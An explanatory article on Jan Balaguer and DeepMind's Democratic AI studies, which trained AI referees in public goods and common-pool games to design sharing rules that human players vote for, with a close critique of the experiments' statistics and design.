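# Jan Balaguer and Democratic AI: training AI to design policies that people vote for

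## Who is Jan Balaguer, and what problem is Democratic AI meant to solve?

Jan Balaguer is a researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind whose recent work uses AI to design rules for sharing money and making decisions in groups. Balaguer and a DeepMind colleague, Raphael Koster, are joint first authors of *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), which introduced Democratic AI, a method for training an AI system to propose a policy that the people subject to it will vote for. They and their colleagues tested the method on a small economic game played for real money. Four players pay coins into a common fund, the fund grows, and a referee shares it out. Overall, the AI's way of sharing won more votes than three rules drawn from political philosophy, though not in every version of the game.

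Before working on Democratic AI, Balaguer studied how people make decisions. Balaguer's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Decision-making with hierarchical representations in humans* (2018), combined behavioural tasks with brain imaging to study how people organise a problem into larger and smaller parts. In one experiment, volunteers planned journeys through a virtual subway. Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* that the volunteers planned by line and change of line instead of station by station. Two co-authors of that paper link it to the later work. Demis Hassabis is a founder of DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield is the last-named author of the Democratic AI study. Balaguer had worked with Summerfield since 2012, according to the user-edited genealogy site Neurotree.

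The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Balaguer as first author of two companion papers from 2022, *HCMD-zero* and *The Good Shepherd*, on other ways to train a machine to design rules. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), with Balaguer as fourth author, later studied a shared pool of resources that a group can sustain or deplete, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Balaguer also co-wrote a 2022 paper on language models that draft statements a divided group can accept. He then worked with Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) on *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, which describes training language models to stand in for individual members of a group.

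The best-known successor to the 2022 language-model paper is the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in the *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Balaguer is not a co-author and appears only in the acknowledgements, among those thanked for conversation, feedback and technical help. The latest evidence of Balaguer's current post is from June 2025, when Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) declared in *Deep mechanism design* that Balaguer, a co-author, was an employee of Google DeepMind and a shareholder in its parent company. All of Balaguer's work on group decisions is joint, and its arguments belong to the teams rather than to Balaguer alone.

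### Disagreement as the alignment problem

In AI research, "value alignment" is the problem of building systems that behave as people would want. Koster and colleagues start from the difficulty that people want incompatible things, rather than the difficulty of telling a machine what they want. Economists and political scientists have long argued over which arrangements make a society fair or efficient. A team training a "fair" AI therefore has to pick a side before training starts, and the team's own politics can end up in the system.

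Koster and colleagues train the AI to win votes instead of giving it a definition of fairness. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a score. Here the score is the number of votes its policy would win. The system is therefore rewarded for producing equality if voters care about it, or for punishing people who contribute nothing if that matters more to them. Koster and colleagues describe the approach, which adds an election, as an extension of earlier participatory methods, including Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on training agents from human preferences.

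The researchers still make some value choices when they rely on votes. They decide who votes, what the options are, and that every player's vote counts equally. But these are choices about procedure, which societies have long argued about, whereas few outsiders would ever see a formula for fairness written into a training objective. Votes are also easy to count, and an experimenter can give people a reason to vote sincerely. In the study, players went on to earn money under a referee chosen according to their votes.

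Koster and colleagues describe Democratic AI as a research tool for developing policies, and they reject the idea of "AI government". In their account, elected representatives would still decide whether to put any of the policies into effect.

### Choosing the rules of a game

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that determines what each person receives based on what people do. Tax codes, auctions and systems for counting votes are mechanisms. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose these rules so that people's choices lead to the result the designer wants. The designer cannot just give resources to whoever values them most, because only the participants know what they value, and they may have reasons to lie.

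Tacchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction in which two buyers want the same asset. If the higher bidder gets it at a price the seller fixed in advance, a bigger bid costs nothing extra, so both buyers exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, both have a reason to bid less than the asset is worth to them. If the winner pays the loser's bid, a buyer's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so their best bid is what the asset is worth to them. Changing the payment rule is enough to make the same buyers bid honestly.

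Economists have applied similar reasoning to matching organs with patients and pupils with schools. However, Tacchetti and colleagues note that even the auction of two items to two bidders has only a partial solution. Theorists also tend to assume that participants are rational, while real people may favour equal splits regardless of who contributed, or think only a step or two ahead. When nobody can derive the best rule on paper, machine learning might be able to search for one, provided that it has a good enough model of how people behave.

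### The game and three ways to share the fund

The test case is a version of the public goods game, which economists have used for decades to study cooperation. Four players play 10 rounds, and each receives the same endowment of coins at the start of every round. One player, chosen at random as the head player, receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, receive equal endowments of 10 coins or fewer, depending on the version. Each player privately divides the endowment between a private account, where coins keep their value, and a common project. The experimenters multiply the coins in the project by 1.6 and share them among the four players, who then see what everyone contributed and received.

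The group gains by investing because the fund grows. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the players hold 22 coins in total if nobody pays in and 35.2 if everybody pays in everything. Whether any one player gains depends on how the referee shares out the fund. Koster and colleagues took three candidate rules for sharing it from political philosophy.

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone receives a quarter of the fund, whatever they paid in.
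- **Libertarian:** each player receives 1.6 times their own contribution. Koster and colleagues cite Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* for this position.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** players receive shares in proportion to the *fraction* of their endowment that they paid in. The idea, for which they cite Ronald Dworkin, is that people should answer for their choices but not for the advantages they started with.

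Let player *i* have endowment *e*ᵢ and contribute *c*ᵢ. Let *C* be the sum of the four contributions and *P* the sum of the four fractions *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ. Player *i*'s payout is 1.6*C*/4 under the strict egalitarian rule, 1.6*c*ᵢ under the libertarian rule, and 1.6*C* × (*c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)/*P* under the liberal egalitarian rule. Under all three rules, the player also keeps the *e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ coins they did not contribute.

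Suppose that in one round the head player pays in 5 of their 10 coins, tail players A and B each pay in all 4 of their coins, and tail player C pays in nothing. The project receives 13 coins, which grow to 20.8.

| Player | Endowment | Paid in | Ends with: strict egalitarian | Ends with: libertarian | Ends with: liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 10.2 | 13 | 9.16 |
| Tail A | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.32 |
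| Tail B | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.32 |
| Tail C | 4 | 0 | 9.2 | 4 | 4 |

Under equal sharing, everybody receives 5.2 coins from the fund, including C, who contributed nothing. C ends with 9.2 coins, while A and B, who also started with 4 coins but contributed them all, end with 5.2. If C had contributed all 4 coins, each share would have risen to 6.8, but C would have finished with 6.8 instead of 9.2, because each coin contributed returns only 0.4 of a coin to the person who gave it. Economists call this a social dilemma, in which the group does best when everyone contributes, but each member does best by letting the others contribute.

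The libertarian rule removes the dilemma by giving each player back 1.6 coins for every coin they contribute. Contributing everything is then the best choice whatever anyone else does, and C can no longer free-ride. But players who start with more also end with more. If all four contribute everything, the head player ends with 16 coins and each tail player with 6.4, so the gap between them grows from 6 coins to 9.6.

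Under the liberal egalitarian rule, A and B do much better, because each has given a whole endowment and the head player only half of one. The four fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2.5, so a player who gives everything receives 20.8/2.5, or 8.32 coins. The head player receives half of that, 4.16, and finishes with 9.16 after adding the 5 coins kept back. Paying in all 10 coins would have left the head player with 9.6, and keeping them all would have left 10, so the head player has a reason to contribute nothing. If that happens, the fund shrinks to 12.8 coins, and A and B drop from 8.32 to 6.4 each.

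### What people did under each rule

In Experiment 1, Koster and colleagues observed how 756 people actually played, rather than calculating how they should. They recruited players in Britain and the United States through online work platforms, put them in live groups of four, and paid each up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. The head player had 10 coins per round and the tail players 2, 4 or 10. Players received detailed instructions about the game, but had to learn how a referee shared the money by playing.

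Under strict egalitarian sharing, the head player's contributions fell over the 10 rounds at all three levels of tail endowment, as contributions usually do in public goods games. Under the libertarian rule, they rose at all three levels. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat, which kept the shared fund smaller for everyone. The trends were modest even where they were significant, with the round number accounting for roughly 1 to 7 per cent of the variation in contributions.

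The order of play complicates the comparison between rules. Every group played its strict egalitarian game first, as a practice block without a referee, and later played under one of the other two rules and under an early AI-designed one. People had therefore had 10 rounds of practice, and had perhaps grown disappointed with one another, before they played with a referee. Koster and colleagues did not balance the order in this experiment, but they did in the larger Experiment 2 and report a nearly identical pattern there, so order is unlikely to explain much of the result.

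They also compared head players whose companions were poorer with head players whose companions were equally well off. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head players gave less when the others had less. Koster and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that inequality can reduce contributions, and conclude that it made their groups less productive. A simpler explanation is that head players stood to lose coins by contributing in the two unequal versions and to gain them in the equal version. If all four players pay in everything under this rule, the head player ends with 6.4 coins when the tail players have 2 each, 8.8 when they have 4, and 16 when they have 10. A head player who pays in nothing always ends with 10. In the equal version, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian formulas give the same payouts.

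The other two rules provide a check, because under them the head player's return on a coin does not depend on what the tail players own. If inequality itself put people off, head players should have contributed less under those rules too. There was no sign of this under strict egalitarian sharing (*P* = 0.745), and the difference under the libertarian rule fell short of significance (*P* = 0.069). The libertarian result is less certain, because the team's January 2022 preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had reported a significant effect. On the published figures, self-interest accounts for most of what the head players did.

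The head player is therefore both the obvious person for a popular rule to take from and the one whose money the others most need. A referee can lose support by letting free riders drag contributions down, by leaving the players very unequal, or by taking so much from the head player that little money goes into the fund. Koster and colleagues reported no votes from Experiment 1, so the experiment doesn't show which of these failures players would mind most.

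## How was the AI trained to win votes, and did people prefer its policy?

Koster and colleagues used machine learning to find a rule that would win votes. They recorded people playing the game, trained neural networks to imitate them, and trained another network to share out the fund in ways that won the imitators' votes. They then tried the resulting rule on new people, used their games as new training data, and repeated the process. The final rule is called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

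### Imitating the players

The last training run alone used about ten million games, far more than anyone could pay people to play, so the team built virtual players, neural networks that copy how people contribute. Koster and colleagues report in their preprint that the training data contained 4,809 ten-round games, all from pilot studies and played under many different rules, including earlier versions of HCRM.

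Each virtual player is a neural network that stands for one person. In every round it receives 16 numbers, four for each of the four players: endowment, last contribution, that contribution as a fraction of endowment, and last payout. It also has a memory of earlier rounds. It outputs a probability for each contribution the person could make, from nothing to the whole endowment. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what real players did next, and the team checked the fit on the games of 384 new people.

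Virtual players also had to vote. Here the researchers wrote down a formula, because their pilot studies had shown what best predicted a person's vote: how much a referee had paid them relative to their endowment. Let *R*(A) be a player's payout divided by their endowment, added up over the 10 rounds under referee A, and let *R*(B) be the same sum under referee B. The probability of a vote for A is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference:

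*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)]))

If both referees pay a player the same, the player is equally likely to vote for either. Suppose A pays a player 4 coins more than B over the whole game. For a tail player with an endowment of 4, the difference divided by the endowment is 1, and the probability of a vote for A is 80 per cent. For the head player, with an endowment of 10, the result is only 0.4, and the probability is 64 per cent. The value 1.4 sets how steeply the probability rises with this result, and a wide range of other values led to similar rules.

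The formula leaves out the coins that players keep. It therefore counts a head player who pays in 5 coins and gets 4 back as better served than one who pays in nothing and keeps all 10. The formula only had to predict votes, and it would be an odd measure of how well off players are.

A harder problem is that the virtual players imitate people who played under other rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the approach. The designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but can only observe how people behave under that rule once it exists. Repeating the loop reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

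### Training the rule-maker

Votes are always for one referee over another, so the AI needed an opponent to train against. Koster and colleagues chose it by extending the three philosophical rules into a whole family with two settings, *w* and *v*. The first sets how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution instead of other people's. The second sets how far contributions count as fractions of endowment instead of in coins. Write *ρ*ᵢ for the fraction *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ, and *c̄* and *ρ̄* for the averages of the other three players. With *C* and *P* as before, player *i* receives

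*v* × 1.6(*C*/*P*)[*wρ*ᵢ + (1 − *w*)*ρ̄*] + (1 − *v*) × 1.6[*wc*ᵢ + (1 − *w*)*c̄*]

Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = 0 gives the libertarian rule, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian one. With *w* = 1/4, everybody gets the same amount whatever *v* is.

The team then ran a tournament in which rules from this family competed in pairs for the votes of virtual players. Liberal egalitarian beat all the others and became the training opponent. In the preprint's results, it took about 65 per cent of the votes against rules that ignored a player's own contribution, but only 53.3 per cent against libertarian and 50.6 per cent against a rule halfway between libertarian and liberal egalitarian.

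The rule-maker is a neural network that receives each player's endowment, contribution and fraction contributed for the current round. It returns four shares that add up to 1, so it always pays out the whole fund. Its structure guarantees that swapping two players' seats swaps their payouts and changes nothing else. In each training step, the computer simulated 512 games under the rule-maker and 512 under liberal egalitarian, paired them, and added the 2,048 voting probabilities. It then changed the network's weights slightly to raise the total. After 10,000 steps, the researchers froze the network.

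Finding that direction takes some care, because a change in the rule affects votes by two routes. It changes what players receive for the contributions they have already made, and it changes what they contribute in later rounds. Ordinary calculus handles the first route. It can't handle the second directly, because players contribute whole coins, so the team used a standard estimate. If *J* is the number of votes and *p*(*c*) the probability that a virtual player makes the contribution it made, the direction of change is the average over many games of

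∇*J* + *J* × ∇Σ log *p*(*c*)

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the network's weights. The second term makes contributions more likely if they occurred in games that won many votes. The sum starts at round 2, since nobody has seen the referee act before their first contribution.

The researchers also gave the rule-maker no memory, so it could not reward or punish players for what they contributed in earlier rounds. This protects players' privacy to some extent, because the rule-maker cannot track their history. It also meant that, for any set of endowments, the team could plot the head player's share of the fund against the fraction the head player contributed and the average fraction the tail players contributed. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, reached a similar rule by another route and thought memory would have made such an analysis impossible.

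### The rule it found

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, HCRM pays players according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. Unlike that rule, it returns almost nothing until a player contributes about half.

HCRM penalizes partial contributions and gives the proceeds to the players who contribute most. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and three pay in everything while the fourth pays in 4. Under liberal egalitarian, the fourth player gets back 6.4 coins and ends with 12.4. Under HCRM, they get back close to nothing and end with little more than the 6 they kept, which is less than the 10 they would have had if they had paid in nothing. Most of the 6.4 coins go to the other three players instead. If the fourth player also pays in everything, all four are in the same position, so each must receive a quarter of the fund and end with 16.

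"Almost nothing below half" describes what happens to people who give little while others give more, not a fixed threshold. The network always pays out the whole fund and treats identical players identically, so if all four of these players contributed 3 coins, each would get back 4.8, the same as under the other rules. The drawings also average the three tail players together, so they summarize the rule but don't give a formula that someone could apply by hand.

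### The votes

In Experiments 2 and 3, new groups started with the same practice rounds as in Experiment 1. They then played 10 rounds under HCRM and 10 under a rival, in balanced order, and voted for the one they wanted for four bonus rounds. HCRM beat strict egalitarian with 513 of 776 votes (66.1 per cent, though Koster and colleagues print 66.2) and libertarian with 450 of 740 (60.8 per cent). Koster and colleagues report a narrower win over liberal egalitarian, with 54.5 per cent. HCRM also won 57.2 per cent of votes against a fourth rule, which the AI had learned from simulated self-interested players instead of imitations of people.

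The table breaks the results down by endowment, using the vote counts in the preprint by Koster and colleagues.

| Tail players' endowment | HCRM's share against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Virtual players' forecast against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule learned from self-interested players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
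| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 51.6% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 51.5% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 51.9% | 48.0% |
| All | 66.1% | 60.8% | 53.8% | – | 57.2% |

This section gives HCRM's share of the vote against liberal egalitarian as 53.8 per cent, not 54.5, because the published figures are inconsistent. In the paper's text, HCRM has 951 of 1,744 votes, but in the preprint's table the same 951 votes come from 1,768 voters. Two other numbers in the published paper support the larger total. The team report 2,508 participants in Experiment 2, which equals 740 plus 1,768 and seems to leave out the 776 who voted on strict egalitarian. They also report 4,776 participants in the first three experiments, a sum that only works with 1,768. *Publisher Correction* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which followed in August,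 changed only the order of Balaguer's first name and surname. The mismatch is too small to change the overall win, and anyone could settle it from the data released with the paper.

The spread across endowments matters much more. With tail players on 2 coins, HCRM lost to liberal egalitarian by 162 votes to 210. In the published text, Koster and colleagues pool this version with the next most unequal one, report a combined 47.4 per cent of votes for HCRM (*P* = 0.897), and conclude that the two rules were equally good alternatives. However, their one-tailed test could detect only whether HCRM had done better than chance, so even a crushing defeat would have produced a *P* value near 1 instead of a significant result.

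If the 372 votes in the most unequal version were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, about 1.5 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because players who share a game have reasons to vote alike. Even so, the evidence leans towards a real preference for liberal egalitarian. This version is also not far-fetched, since the researchers compare its inequality to that of contemporary Russia.

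HCRM's largest win over liberal egalitarian came when all four players had 10 coins, so there was no rich player to take from. Excluding that version of the game, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent. When some players were richer than others, HCRM roughly tied with the best human-made rule, doing better at moderate inequality and worse at the extreme.

HCRM beat both liberal egalitarian and libertarian when all players started with equal endowments, a condition in which those two mechanisms give the same payouts. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that HCRM overpaid generous players, which presumably helped people who had not been told the rule discover sooner that contributing was worthwhile. If so, HCRM was popular partly because it helped players learn the game, and it might be less popular among players who already understood it.

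Votes simulated with the virtual players showed little of this pattern. The simulations gave the AI's policy 51 or 52 per cent of the vote against liberal egalitarian at every level of inequality, while its real share ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. The virtual players were good enough for training a popular policy, but they were poor predictors of the levels of inequality at which it would be popular.

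### Did the AI need data from people?

Experiment 3 tested whether it helped to train the AI with players that imitated people. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule-maker in the same way, but with simulated players that pursued only their own earnings. Each player started with a random level of generosity. After every round, it calculated whether giving slightly more or less would have earned it more, assuming nobody else changed, and moved in that direction. The calculation used the referee's exact rule. These players voted by the same formula as the earlier virtual players, so this version still relied on human data for its model of voting.

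With unequal endowments, the resulting rule paid mainly the tail players, who made up three of the four voters, and neglected the head player. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, and the fund shrank for everyone, including the tail players. Groups earned significantly less in total than under HCRM. The simulated head players presumably kept contributing for longer than real ones because they adjusted their generosity step by step, while real people could just stop.

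The 736 voters preferred HCRM by 421 to 315. The team take this as a sign that human data may be crucial, and the votes at moderate inequality support this. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that the rival failed even at the highest inequality, because HCRM took 156 of 292 votes in the two most unequal versions, a lead of 20 that could easily be due to chance. The two rules tied when endowments were equal, so the self-interested players were an adequate substitute for people in that case.

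### Could people have done as well?

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 61 people who had played the game before and trained them as referees. The referees completed a tutorial and a quiz, then practised on three full games with virtual players, learning after each one how many votes they had won. They then refereed for real groups, earning £2 for each vote they won. Koster and colleagues report that players gave HCRM 62.4 per cent of the votes. Some players dropped out, but in the 43 games that everyone finished, HCRM won 62.2 per cent of the 172 votes.

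The human referees responded less than HCRM did to what people contributed. They were reluctant to give the head player a very low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who had contributed most of their small endowments. Unlike HCRM, they could remember earlier rounds, which gave them an advantage.

The researchers delayed HCRM's decisions to match human reaction times, so that speed wouldn't decide the vote. They overshot, and HCRM took 40 seconds on average while the human referees took 33. The contest was still lopsided, because the referees had three practice games and HCRM had about ten million. The referees were also ordinary players, not specialists in taxation or public goods, so Experiment 4 shows that HCRM beats what an interested amateur comes up with in an hour. They faced HCRM only with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The researchers didn't use the version in which tail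 players get 2 coins, partly because their simulations had shown that liberal egalitarian was the best rule there.

Vice covered the study under the headline *Google's 'Democratic AI' Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America*. No experiment supports that claim, because HCRM was never tested against any country's actual policy. In the article, Balaguer described the work more modestly, as fundamental research "explored in a toy domain".

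### What the voters knew, and what they voted for

Players knew the two referees only as A and B, and nobody told them that one was an AI. As in Experiment 1, they learned each rule only by playing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have voted differently after hearing the rules described, or might have favoured a human referee simply for being human. Hiding the labels helps measure how well a rule works for people, but it makes the votes a poor guide to whether anyone would accept such a rule from a machine.

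HCRM's 66 per cent win over the strict egalitarian referee is probably its least informative, because the experiment's design may have put that rival at a disadvantage. The screens showed each referee's decision as a change to an equal split, so the strict egalitarian referee appeared to do nothing. Players had also just played 10 practice rounds of equal sharing, long enough for contributions to fall. The team ran extra groups with a block of libertarian play after the practice rounds and reported that HCRM still won, but didn't give the numbers.

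People voted mostly for the referee that paid them more. In a statistical analysis of the votes, Koster and colleagues found that payout relative to endowment was the only factor that predicted votes in the matchups with all four rivals. The group's total contributions did not predict votes in any of them. After voting, players also said, among other things, which referee was fairer, which was better for the majority, and which was better for them personally. The answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of the vote. Views about fairness also predicted it, but these answers are hard to trust. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarian, although no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. They may have rated the referee they liked more highly on every quality.

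In the procedure that Koster and colleagues describe, a lottery chose the referee for the bonus rounds. Each of the four votes was worth a 25 per cent chance, so a lone dissenter had one chance in four of getting their way. The word "majority" can therefore mislead in the published paper's abstract, which describes HCRM as having won the majority vote, and in Tacchetti and colleagues' later statement that a simple majority rule combined the votes. The AI's training score was also the total number of votes, not the number of groups won. A rule that wins one group by four votes to none and loses the next by three to one gets 62.5 per cent of the votes but wins only half of the elections.

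## Does the method work with fewer assumptions or a different goal?

HCRM depended a good deal on choices the researchers made by hand. They picked the liberal egalitarian rule as its training opponent, wrote the formula that predicted votes, and made votes the goal. Balaguer and several of the same colleagues later trained rules without a chosen opponent, and trained them for the group's earnings instead of its votes.

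### A rule that competes with itself

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer and colleagues used the same public goods game, endowments and multiplier, but gave the AI no rival rule to beat. The AI began by dividing the fund at random and then competed for votes against copies of itself.

Training went through seven cycles. In each one, groups of four people played two 10-round games and voted on which one to repeat in a third. Both games used the same version of the rule. The researchers then trained virtual players on all the games collected so far, and adjusted the rule-maker to win more of the virtual players' votes against a copy of itself. New people played under the adjusted rule in the next cycle.

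Asking people to choose between two games with the same rule is still useful, because people don't play the same way twice. If the head player happens to put in 8 coins a round in one game and only 2 in the other, the tail players will probably receive more in the first game and vote for it. Over many groups, the votes show which patterns of contributions and payouts people like, and the computer can adjust the rule to produce more of them.

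The model of voting gives each game a score using a simple weighted sum of 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the 10 rounds. The weights are learned, and the game with the higher score is more likely to get the vote. This model doesn't need the HCRM team's assumption that payout relative to endowment is what matters.

However, the votes compare only what happens to vary under one rule, so they carry little information about a rule that nobody has yet played. Balaguer and colleagues therefore changed the rule cautiously, making 2,000 small adjustments in each of the early cycles and 10,000 in the last. Training longer in each cycle would have required fewer rounds of data collection but relied more on guesses about how people would behave under unfamiliar rules. They stopped after the seventh cycle, when the newest version did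 almost no better than earlier ones in simulated elections.

Altogether, the training involved 1,656 people in 414 groups. Each group played three games, for a total of 1,242, about a quarter of the 4,809 used for HCRM. The study cost roughly $40,000.

In the final test, new players gave HCMD-zero 54.3 per cent of their votes against liberal egalitarian. This is close to HCRM's share, so the researchers used much less data with little loss of popularity. But the result is weak evidence that people prefer HCMD-zero to liberal egalitarian. After allowing for players in the same group voting alike, Balaguer and colleagues report *P* < 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Group earnings and inequality were about the same under both rules. Tacchetti and colleagues later described HCMD-zero as "more popular than strong baseline social planning policies conceived by humans", but the test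 included only one such policy and the result was borderline.

HCMD-zero learned a rule similar to HCRM's. Both give almost nothing back to players who contribute a small fraction of their endowment, and HCMD-zero's rule became harsher as training went on. In one case, the tail players had 8 coins each and contributed 2, while the head player contributed nothing. The head player's share of the fund was about 17 per cent after the fourth cycle and 6.1 per cent after the seventh. HCMD-zero was never trained against liberal egalitarian, so HCRM's penalty for low contributions is unlikely to be just a way to beat that opponent. However, the two systems used the same game and similar network designs, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

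Balaguer and colleagues also checked whether people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. Virtual players trained on the first two cycles predicted contributions in the fourth cycle 23.3 per cent worse than virtual players trained on all four. Adding the third cycle cut the gap to 13.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the gaps to shifts in behaviour, which would explain why they needed to keep collecting data. But some of the difference arose because the best-scoring virtual players were larger networks that had already seen the games they were tested on.

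### Rewarding a rule for how players learn

Players learn during a game as well as between versions of a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that if the players and the rule-maker adapt at the same speed, the rule always suits how the players behaved a moment ago. They compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step to the same side to avoid each other.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) dealt with the problem by nesting one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, the rule stays fixed while simulated players play under it repeatedly. After each game, every player shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that would have raised its own earnings. The computer adds up the rule's score over all these games. In the outer loop, it adjusts the rule to raise that total, replaces the players with new ones who start from random strategies,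 and repeats the process. A rule that produces good results quickly therefore scores higher than one that produces them only after players have spent a long time learning.

The team calculated the adjustment in two ways. One method uses calculus to trace how a small change in the rule alters what the players later learn, which requires full knowledge of how they learn. The other, called evolutionary strategies, tries 256 slightly altered versions of the rule and shifts the rule towards those that scored well. It needs only the scores, so in principle it could work with players whose thinking nobody can inspect.

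Balaguer and colleagues first tried both methods on 12 matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions and a small table gives their payoffs. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the trained agent was one of the two players. Its strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It matched the best of the alternative strategies, such as tit-for-tat, in 11 games and beat them all only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent was scored on its own earnings, so the results show that it could steer a learning partner, but not that the partner benefited.

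In a version of the public goods game, the team gave the agent the more public-spirited goal of maximizing the four players' total earnings. This leaves little room for improvement. With a multiplier of 1.6, the group can end a round with at most 1.6 times its coins, however the referee shares them. Under the libertarian rule, each player already does best by contributing everything, and once everyone does, the total can't go any higher. An AI can therefore beat that rule only by getting people to contribute everything sooner. The agent's score also doesn't reflect how the money is divided among the players.

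To test the rule with people, Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four and gave the players unequal endowments of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each group played once under equal sharing and then under two other rules. The AI's rule produced higher average earnings than equal sharing, random sharing, and sharing based on either the number of coins or the fraction of their endowment that players contributed. However, the researchers give no significance test for this comparison, and many players dropped out. The software replaced dropouts with random moves, which made up 39 per cent of all responses. The researchers excluded these moves from the analysis, but the remaining data are still affected because the people who stayed had been reacting to them. The test therefore makes it plausible that the rule works with people but doesn't establish it.

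### A fund that can run dry

In the public goods game, players get new coins each round, whatever happened in the last one. Many real resources, such as fish stocks, don't renew so reliably. In the 2025 common-pool study, Koster and colleagues trained an AI to maximise earnings from a fund that players could exhaust.

The fund starts at 200 units, and a manager divides it among four players. Each player keeps some units and returns the rest, which grow by 40 per cent. The fund can't exceed 200, and if it reaches zero it never recovers. If the manager hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the fund refills and the players keep 57. Over the study's 40 rounds, they could collect about 2,280 units this way, compared with 200 if they kept everything in the first round. But each player is tempted to keep more and let the others refill the fund.

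Koster and colleagues compared the AI with three simple ways to divide the fund: equally, in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and an even mixture of the two. Forty groups played under each. Equal sharing encouraged free-riding, and only 5 per cent of games reached round 40 with all four players still active. Proportional sharing kept the fund going in 60 per cent of games, but never with all four players active. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return for the rest of the game.

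The AI's groups earned about 150 per cent more than groups under proportional sharing, the most productive of the simple rules. Their Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional sharing. It was around 0.1 under equal and mixed sharing, but mainly because everyone had earned so little. Equality wasn't part of the AI's training goal, but among its games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher earnings tended to be more equal. Under proportional sharing, higher earnings went with greater inequality.

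Unlike HCRM, the AI had a memory and could see how much was left in the fund. It shared more equally when the fund was full and became stricter as the fund ran down. When players returned too little, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a more generous offer. Under proportional sharing, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that behaves in a similar way. Let *R* be the number of units in the fund, *c*ᵢ the number that player *i* returned in the previous round, and *C* the number that all four returned. Player *i* receives

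*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/*C*, where *w* = (*R*/200)²²

Here *w* is the weight on equal sharing. The table shows what the rule offers to a player who returned nothing and to a player who returned half of the group's total.

| Units in the fund | *w* | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who returned half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 180 | about 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
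| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 50 |

A free rider gets a full share when the fund is full, a small amount when a tenth of it is gone, and almost nothing when half is gone. Free riders get another chance as soon as the others have refilled the fund, so the rule doesn't need a long record of past play. The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it gave the highest earnings in simulations. With a gentler curve, returning players received too little to take a useful part in the game.

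With new players, the simple rule earned about as much as the AI and produced less inequality. This suggests that the researchers had correctly identified what made the AI's policy work. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports a related pattern in simulated networks where players belong to several overlapping funds. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, proportional sharing kept it at about half with high inequality, and a trained AI brought it close to 100 per cent. Simple mixtures of equal and proportional sharing could again replace the AI. But in networks where some members had many more connections than others, the best mixture depended on the number of connections. The simulated players changed strategy according to a fixed formula, so the study can't show whether people would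 behave the same way or would like the rules.

### Higher earnings or higher approval?

Koster and colleagues used their new data to train a second version of the AI, then tested it and the simple rule in 80 groups each. Groups under the AI earned slightly more (*z* = 2.35, *P* < 0.05), but inequality among them was clearly higher (*z* = 5.64). Players preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

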